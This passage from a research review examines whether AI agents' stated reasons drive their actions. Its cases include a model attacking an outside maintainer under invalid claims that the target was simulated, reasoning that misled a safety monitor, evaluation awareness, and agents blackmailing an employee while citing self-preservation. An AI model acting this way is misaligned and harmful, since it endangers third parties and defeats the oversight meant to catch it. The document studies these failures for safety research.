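The AISI study also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often they appeared in the models' answers. The most common, found in 90% of the answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of the answers, it argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

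In 17% of the answers, the model used a circular argument that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This assumes that the exercise called for the attack. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that the model's training favoured conclusions that let it finish its task, but they knew too little about the training to confirm this. They listed only arguments they had noticed in the models'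 answers, so they might have missed poor arguments that the maintainer was real, but they report seeing none that were clearly invalid.

The timing of the model's answers is further evidence. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those turns and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, had no bearing in six, and supported a link in one. Mythos 5 therefore became more likely to state a belief that suited what it was doing, even though in most runs the evidence was judged to count against that belief.

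The check for hallucination is harder to apply to the replays because the maintainer in them really was simulated. Mythos 5's claim that the maintainer was simulated was therefore false in July and true in October, but the information it had been given did not support the claim either time. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays included reasoning about whether the results of its actions were simulated, so the main result is unlikely to be explained by the model noticing that the replays were artificial and correctly concluding that no one could be hurt. GPT-6 Astra suspected simulation so often that the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

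### Would the attack have stopped if the reason were false?

Anthropic had investigated a similar question in September, after separate incidents during its own security exercises. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

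In one of its tests, researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs at only 1% of its steps. At 72% it had described the results as part of the simulation, and at the rest it hadn't raised the question. The model could read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

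The researchers also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue. These edits and the AISI replays show which kinds of information changed the model's actions.

| Study | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | up to 16 clarifications in the summary | continued in every replay |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | the clarifications and an order not to attack | continued in 3 of 25 replays |
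| Anthropic | signs that the system was real, just before the model settled on its plan | went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without them |
| Anthropic | one line stating that the system was live on the public internet | never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Anthropic | a reminder of the task's scope, as the latest message | stopped 90% of the time |
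| Anthropic | the same reminder, three turns earlier | stopped 40% of the time |

With the added signs in the third row, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions stayed the same. By the standard of the hint experiments, the action did not depend on a belief that the system was probably simulated.

In the fourth row, however, the model gave up its original plan when it could no longer doubt that the system was real, so its claim "this is a simulation" had some effect on its actions. Perhaps the model went ahead as long as it could find any possibility that its target was simulated. This would explain why weaker evidence changed its words but not its actions, and why it produced so many poor arguments for a simulation. The stated reason would then be part of what allowed the action, even though the model hadn't drawn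 that reason from the evidence.

The AISI replays fit this account less well, because the attack continued even though several of the 16 clarifications were also explicit. Placement and timing could explain the difference. Anthropic's decisive line came at the start of the latest result, before the model had committed itself, whereas the AISI clarifications were scattered through a long summary of an attack already under way. In the last two rows of the table, an instruction lost more than half of its effect after three turns of the model's own activity, which Anthropic describes as momentum. Nobody has yet tested the same sentence in both positions in the same scene.

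The models' answers to direct questions are also unreliable evidence of their beliefs. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, without receiving new evidence, called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

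The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. The model may have represented the target as real while it acted but written that it was not, or it may have judged the situation differently when acting than when answering questions. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model expressed more confidence in some statements than its internal state reflected, but one of those tools produces written descriptions that can themselves be confabulated.

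Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the September study, gave a reason that was better supported. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the assumption did influence its decision to attack. The assumption was also wrong, and the model had hardly checked it. The reason was therefore ungrounded but at least partly faithful, like that of the shopkeeper with the outdated memory.

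### When "it is only a test" explains good behaviour

Believing it is being tested can also make a model more careful. To see how common such attacks were, the AISI researchers created 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside its scope. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The later Anthropic models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1%.

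When the later models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its reasoning traces, although it identified such a purpose in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If they were, "this is out of scope" may be a sound reason that wasn't enough on its own to stop them.

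The models' stated reasons for holding back also suggest how they would behave under other conditions. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a step they couldn't complete. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step in any run, so its record looks as good as Opus 5.5's. But if its stated reasons are the real ones, we would expect it to attack more often with the obstacles removed, which we wouldn't expect of a model that had refused on principle. The AISI researchers draw the same inference but didn't compare runs with and without the obstacles.

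A model may also act on a suspicion of being tested without writing it down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, in transcripts from its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

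The reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as human readers. Anthropic tested its new monitors, language models that read reasoning traces for signs of recklessness or sabotage, on the incidents it had studied. They would have missed only the incident involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checked this claim against the network connection records would have been more likely to detect that it was false.

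## Edited reasoning traces, which test whether the reason led to the action

Planted hints and replayed incidents change the information a model receives. These tests show which facts a choice depends on, but not whether the written reason affected it. To test that, a researcher has to edit the reason and let the agent continue from there.

### Rerunning an agent from a saved point

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the steps where agents go wrong, replaces one step of a run with an alternative and then reruns all the later steps, including tool calls and observations. It can't reuse the original later steps because they followed from the step that was replaced.

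To test the invented shopkeeper's reason, a researcher would restore the village's database and the agent's prompt to the moment after the agent wrote "stock is low". The researcher would then change that sentence to "stock is plentiful", leave the four sacks in the inventory, and let the model write its decision. The test requires many runs with the edited sentence and as many with the original.

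If refusals become much rarer after the edit, the sentence influenced the decision. If they don't, low stock may still be the cause, because the number of sacks is also in the model's prompt.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the edits that most later studies build on. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning traces short and asked for an immediate answer, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text, and replaced it with rows of dots.

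In one algebra question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After an edit to the model's reasoning trace changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the trace.

How much the model relied on its traces varied widely by task. On three sets of science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra. Dots in place of a trace did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the trace made little difference, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden information.

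### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied this kind of test to an agent running on GPT-4o and described it in the notation of causal models:

sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₍<ᵢ₎; θ) + εᵢ

a = f_a(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

Each reasoning step sᵢ depends on the question q, the earlier steps, the model's parameters θ and the randomness of sampling, εᵢ. The answer a depends on the question and the whole trace. An intervention, written do(s_k = s′_k), replaces step k with a contradictory one. The agent then writes the later steps afresh and reaches a new answer, a*. The score for faithfulness is:

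φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

S measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. If the edit was strong and S is still above a set threshold, the run counts as a violation. ρ is the share of violations.

Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions. Another model reversed the logic of the first step in each trace, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the answers were.

| Questions | Average φ | Violations |
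|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer barely changed (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh calls this pattern "causal decoupling" and concludes that such traces are "Reasoning Theater".

The difference between mathematics and factual questions agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results, but the percentages are less certain. The overall violation rate of 0.767 comes from only 30 traces. The rates in the table can't come from the same 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12, which makes at least 35. Khanzadeh tested one agent with one kind of edit, always at the first step, and gives no values for the thresholds. Khanzadeh also reports no reruns of unedited traces, so ordinary variation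 between runs might explain some of the changed answers in mathematics.

The choice of questions is a more basic problem. The agent had learned that humans cause global warming, and a good reasoner would return to that answer after reading a false premise.

### When a model repairs the planted error

Khanzadeh observed that the agent often detected the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer. Khanzadeh treats this as evidence that the trace is not essential to the answer. But a model can only correct an error in its trace if it is using the trace. Similarly, an accountant who corrects a wrong figure in the books will arrive at the same total as before, but has still used the books.

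Such repairs are common. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open models in seven ways, including adding wrong steps, invented facts and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They made each edit at five points in the trace and let the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. When the researchers inserted a false statement about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation.

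Expressions of doubt like this one rose well above their usual 15% of sentences after most edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing had seemed to be a harmless control in 2023, but it reduced these models' accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it kept the meaning. A researcher who reverses an agent's reason should therefore keep its tone, because otherwise a change in the action might come from the added confidence rather than the reversed reason.

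When an edit to the reasoning doesn't change an agent's action, the agent may have ignored the edit or corrected it in later reasoning. A researcher can distinguish these by asking for the action immediately after the edit. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to their grid-world agent's reasoning saying that its second choice of move was correct, then made it choose immediately. The agent switched to that move in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. So text can strongly influence an action chosen right after it, even if the model might overcome that influence by reasoning further.

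Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried to build the difference between open and silent repair into their measure. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed the argument at the start of a model's trace and compared the result with an ordinary run. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- In the ordinary run, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer agree, or the text explains why they differ.
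- The same is true of the run with the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Twelve open models failed at least one condition in 49.7% of cases. Most failures came from inconsistency in the edited run. Typically, the model made a silent correction, accepting the false argument in its trace and then giving the right answer without explaining the change. It is fair to count this as a failure, because a reader of the trace would not know where the answer came from. A model that identifies the flaw meets the second condition. But it can still be counted as unfaithful if it fully repairs the error by returning to its original reasoning and answer, because the third condition, as Han and colleagues define it, requires something to have changed.

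This helps explain why mathematics scored only 28% here, compared with 70% for legal questions, although the earlier studies found that mathematical answers depend most on the trace. A model has to correct a wrong step in a calculation to get the right answer, but it can argue from a doubtful premise to a defensible legal conclusion.

Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples also lowered the faithfulness score, from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. This reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy had no statistically significant link with faithfulness once Han and colleagues had allowed for differences between models and tasks.

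### Late steps, and the runs that researchers leave out

An edit's effect also depends on where it falls. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time and deleted everything after it, so that the model had no chance to repair the error in writing. They measured the margin (LD) by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one:

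NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. On school arithmetic, the average score was about 96 for two small models, Llama and DeepSeek, and 61 for a third, Gemma. On a logic task, DeepSeek scored 84 and Llama 21, while Gemma scored −52 even though it answered 99% of the questions correctly. Gemma's score was negative because corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

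Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning has little or negative influence after about 70 to 85% of the trace, but their results vary. The most influential step ranged from the fifth of eight to the last of sixteen, and when it is the last, there are no later steps in which influence could decline. Corrupting an early step also removed more of the trace than corrupting a late one, which makes the positions hard to compare. If late text does tend to matter less, that would be a problem for simulations, because the sentence a reader quotes as the agent's reason may be a summary written just before the action.

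Ye and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly, and von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models could solve. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the results, but it can also make models look more faithful. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived the size of the bias:

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

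C is 1 if the original answer is correct, and A is 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit. The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if A and C tend to be 1 on the same tasks. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, the model GLM-5.3 changed its answer correctly after the edit 50.7% of the time overall, and 58.1% of the time on tasks it had originally solved. It had solved 51.5% of them, so its rate on the rest was about 43%. The gap was also positive for three other models, at 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only one of those gaps was statistically significant.

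Pan and Pan changed a number in the task rather than a sentence in the trace, so the size of the gap may differ for edited traces. The formula holds for any selection of this kind. A researcher who examines only the wargame runs that ended in a nuclear strike is also selecting by outcome, even though decisions in a wargame have no correct answer. The reasons in those runs may have more or less influence than the reasons in the runs left out.

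### Testing a stated motive

Most of these studies used questions with known answers, but Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested an agent's motives. In their fictional scenario, an AI agent can blackmail an employee over an affair, and its reasoning often mentions protecting itself. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they returned to that point 100 times, each time letting the model write something else and continue from there.

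Removed ideas often came back a few sentences later, so the researchers repeated the removal until the idea stayed out and counted the attempts. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the models' choices, even though a reader would probably have quoted the line about survival as the agent's reason. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The experiment doesn't test whether the models might still have had a tendency to protect themselves without writing such sentences.

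Macar and colleagues also found that the source of an edit matters. Inserting handwritten objections to blackmail, or sentences from other traces, barely changed the rate of blackmail. When they let the model generate alternatives and selected one that expressed the same kind of objection, the rate fell much more, and for some traces it fell to zero. The inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Khanzadeh's reversed steps, which a separate model wrote, may have had the same weakness.

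A single edit can also fail to change the answer because the same point appears elsewhere in the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one step usually had no meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

### From rates to one decision

Reruns like those Rivera and colleagues proposed measure how often a model attacks, but a reader of a transcript usually wants to know about one decision. If researchers also reverse the stated reason, they can learn something about a particular attack.

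Suppose an agent attacks in 18 of 20 reruns that keep its stated reason (a rate of 0.9) and in 4 of 20 that reverse it (0.2). The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a run where the agent attacked, it would not have attacked if the reason had been reversed.

Imagine that each run has its own fixed set of random draws, which determine what the agent would do in both versions. Every run then belongs in one of four groups, with shares a, b, c and d:

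| | Would attack with the reason reversed | Would hold back with the reason reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the reason kept | a | b | 0.9 |
| Holds back with the reason kept | c | d | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The reason was necessary in the runs of group b. Since a + c = 0.2, a can't be more than 0.2, so b is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. As a share of all attacks with the reason kept, that is:

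probability of necessity ≥ (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ 0.78

The probability also has an upper limit. Since b + d = 0.8, b can't exceed 0.8, so the probability is at most 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If reversing the reason never causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened, c is 0 and the probability equals its lower limit, about 0.78.

The calculation assumes that the original attack came from the same process as the reruns, with the same model, settings and state of the world. It also assumes that the runs are independent and that the edit changes only the reason, without making the text implausible or more confident. The result depends on what replaces the reason. "The enemy is weak" might be necessary for the attack when the edit replaces it with "the enemy is strong", but not when the edited text says nothing about the enemy. The figure of 0.78 is an average over attacks from this saved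 point, so it applies to a particular attack only if we know nothing else that sets that attack apart.

Twenty runs of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 70 to 97% for the higher attack rate and 8 to 42% for the lower one. By a standard approximation, the interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.46 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with a reason that was necessary in fewer than half of the attacks. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval for the lower bound would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.83.

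### Replaying the same random draws

The four groups are hypothetical as long as each rerun draws new random numbers. A researcher who records the original draws can run the edited version with the same ones. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a way of sampling called Gumbel-max. The program gives each possible token its own random number and picks the token with the highest total:

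next token = the t that maximises log pₜ + Uₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t, and Uₜ is noise from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of selecting token t exactly pₜ.

In this simplified example, the whole decision depends on one token, "attack" or "hold". The probabilities of "attack" and "hold" are 0.9 and 0.1 when the reason is kept, and 0.2 and 0.8 when it is reversed. The table shows two possible recordings of the noise, and each pair of totals lists "attack" first.

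| Noise for "attack" and "hold" | Reason kept | Reason reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.2 | 0.39 and −1.10: attack | −1.11 and 0.98: hold |
| 2.5 and 0.3 | 2.39 and −2.00: attack | 0.89 and 0.08: attack |

Both recordings produce an attack in the original run. Replaying them shows that the reason was necessary for the attack in the upper row but not in the lower row. No number of ordinary reruns could have shown this difference.

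The answer depends on how the program samples. With two options, Gumbel-max always gives an overall probability of necessity of 0.78, because raising the chance of holding back can never turn a "hold" into an "attack". A different program could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and attack if the number is below 0.9 when the reason is kept, or above 0.8 when the reason is reversed. Its attack rates would be the same as with Gumbel-max, but the probability of necessity would be 0.89. As Chatzi and colleagues explain, the model's probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened. The replay describes the original run only if both used the same sampling method.

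Reusing the random seed isn't enough either, because an edit can change the number of tokens, which changes the random numbers that later tokens get. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. In their illustration, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". When they change blue to purple and keep the random numbers fixed, the model continues with "the color of lavender", whereas an ordinary rerun produces a very different continuation.

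If nobody stored the noise, researchers can infer values that would have produced the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a procedure for this, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing. But many values fit the same text, so one transcript leads to a range of alternatives.

Long traces are also difficult because each recorded noise value is tied to a position in the text. If an edit makes a sentence longer or shorter, the values after it apply to different words. In a simulation, the researcher also has to hold constant the random events in the world and the rounding differences on the server.

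A researcher who has a model's parameters, the full prompt and the recorded noise can return the model to the moment before a decision, replace a single thought, and repeat the test as often as needed. This can't be done with people, who can't be returned to the moment before a decision with no memory of having made it. Much of this is also impossible with commercial models. Han and colleagues found that closed models often don't allow direct edits to their reasoning, and that when they supplied the flawed argument in the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as the user's text.

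### Whether a trace explains a decision

Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a reasoning trace should not count as an explanation of how a model reaches its answer. Silent corrections support this view, as do the blackmail traces, in which the stated motive had almost no influence on the action.

The opposing argument is that a model can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations before it writes the next token, so if a decision requires more, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. METR's 2025 results with complicated hints fit this argument.

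*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this on agents that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages said that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3%. Filler text of the same length didn't help, and even an accurate table of the locks did not replace the model's own reasoning.

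They then exchanged the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. With the reasoning from the locked history, the model never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The same reasoning led to 45 moves when the file was unlocked, so the action depended almost entirely on the trace rather than on the facts in the history. But changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the trace's overall plan and conclusions, so editing only the apparent reason would not have revealed the trace's influence. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, responded much less to exchanged reasoning when the lock had changed during the episode.

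The two positions partly answer different questions. Macar and colleagues point out that a trace can influence behaviour without explaining what happens inside the model. Someone who wants to know whether "stock is low" led to a refusal doesn't need a full account of the model's computations. But an influential trace can leave out something that shaped it, as in the hint experiments.

The argument from many steps applies best to simulated decisions that require calculating or tracking changes, such as a shopkeeper working out the remaining stock from a day of sales, a poker player comparing equity with pot odds, or a commander combining several reports to find out which units can still move. If the model can't do the work in one step, editing the intermediate results should change the action, and a stated reason that summarises those results correctly is likely to be the real one.

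Many other choices in simulations need hardly any reasoning steps, such as a citizen voting yes or no, a consumer picking a familiar brand, or a cautious agent refusing a stranger. The objection of Barez and colleagues is strongest here, because the model can make such a choice before it writes anything. A simulated nuclear crisis involves both kinds of choice. Predicting the opponent's move and comparing the options may require written reasoning, while the willingness to use nuclear weapons at all may come from training or from a line in the prompt. The blackmail traces suggest that even a single passage can contain both a plan that influences what the agent does and a motive that does not.

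## Planted preferences, where the true causes are known

Editing a reasoning trace can show that a stated motive had little influence on an action, but it doesn't reveal the real motive. Researchers can get around this by choosing the reasons themselves, training a model to decide by them, and then asking the model for its reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

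### Planting the weights

The models made choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. Each choice was between two options that differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here xᵢ is the value of an attribute, scaled to its usual range, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The training examples never included the weights.

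To find out which weights the models had actually learned, the researchers collected 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression. This method looks for the weights that best predict the choices from the differences dᵢ between the options. In simplified form:

log-odds of choosing A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅

They then showed the model ten more pairs of options per character and asked it to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so the model couldn't work out its weights by reading its own choices.

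In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new characters with no planted preferences.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| planted weights and weights recovered from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| reported and recovered weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| the same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
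| reported and recovered weights for the new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| the same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 means about 55%, so even the trained models could be badly wrong about a particular attribute. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in comparable research on humans is about 0.80, so people's reports are imperfect too.

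These results are more encouraging than those of the hint experiments, but they measure something different. The hint experiments counted the influences a model mentioned without being asked, while Plunkett and colleagues asked directly about five named attributes. A model may be able to report an influence when asked, even if it would not have volunteered it.

### An example with three attributes

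Suppose a character chooses flats by floor area, daylight and quiet, with planted weights of 100, −60 and 20. The character likes large, dark flats. Flat A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on these attributes, and flat B scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6.

A: 100 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 48

B: 100 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 50

The character narrowly prefers B, although most people would probably take A, which is larger and brighter. Under the character's weights, A leads by 40 points on floor area, while B leads by 36 for being darker and by 6 for being quieter. So "B is darker" is a good explanation of this choice, and "B is bigger" would be false. "B is quieter" names a smaller influence, but A would have won without it.

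A researcher who knows only the model's choices has to use the recovered weights instead. The table shows four possible outcomes for this character, with the weights listed in the order area, daylight, quiet.

| What the model does | Recovered weights | Reported weights | Recovered and planted | Reported and recovered | Reported and planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the planted weights and reports them fairly well | 90, −70, 40 | 60, −80, 80 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
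| Uses the planted weights but reports ordinary taste | 90, −70, 40 | 60, 80, 40 | 0.98 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| Uses ordinary taste and reports it | 50, 90, 40 | 60, 80, 40 | −0.76 | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Uses ordinary taste but reports the planted weights | 50, 90, 40 | 90, −70, 40 | −0.76 | −0.88 | 0.98 |

The last three columns are correlations. Comparing the recovered weights with the planted ones shows whether the model learned the preference. If it did not, a poor report might result from failed training rather than poor self-knowledge.

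Comparing the reported weights with the recovered ones shows whether the report describes the model's choices. For example, if a model keeps choosing dark flats but its report gives daylight a large weight, the stated reason is confabulated.

Plunkett and colleagues judged the reported weights against the recovered ones, because comparing them only with the planted weights can be misleading. That comparison would pass a model that can state the planted weights but doesn't use them, and would fail one that accurately reports its ordinary preferences.

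Three attributes are too few for a reliable correlation, and the published figures pool 500 weights. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would get the same score.

### What random weights rule out

If a model chooses flats by ordinary taste, it can score well when reporting its preferences, even with no knowledge of itself, by describing what most people want. Random weights remove this shortcut, because a character is as likely to prefer small flats as large ones. Text about Macbeth can't reveal how much weight he gives to ceiling height, because a random number generator set that weight.

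The fine-tuned models might have kept some of their original preferences, which would make the recovered weights easier to guess. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models the same questions. The original models' reports correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

This protection does not cover the 100 new characters, whose preferences came from the model's existing ideas about what such people would want, so a report based on common opinion could be right about them. The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 shows that the training helped beyond the planted preferences, but part of the gain might come from learning to express common opinion as numbers. The new choices also had the same format, with five attributes to weigh, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training would help a model explain other kinds of decision.

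The experiments also did not show how the models arrived at their reports. Fine-tuning on a character's choices might have separately taught a model to choose dark flats and to say that the character likes them. The report would then be accurate without depending on the preference. Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett, later called this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

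Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about itself. They also point out that the planted preference weights are stable traits, which differ from the computation behind a particular choice. A stored fact can be out of date, or true in general but wrong about an unusual decision.

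### Accurate reports that appear late in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained Qwen3-32B on the characters' choices and never on reports. The results show that a model can evidently act on a preference well before it can describe it. Early in training, the recovered weights already correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

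Smaller Qwen models learned to choose equally well but did not learn to describe their choices. Two of them tended to report the reverse of their actual preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why. Restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a medium-sized model made its reports much more accurate. This suggests that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

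They then looked for evidence that the choice and the report had a common cause. For 32 new characters, they trained a small add-on for the early version of the model and another for the late version. They estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also did more to restore the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

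This is evidence against causal bypassing in those models, since a report that merely accompanied the preference would not depend on the same parts. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't certify an individual model, let alone an individual report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", reaching the right answer by an unrelated route.

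### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

If a model can observe its own workings, it should have an advantage over an outsider who can't, which researchers call privileged self-access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for this by asking models to predict their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

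Llama 70B and GPT-4o were both trained on the same kind of facts about Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

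In another test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions were not just memories of its earlier answers.

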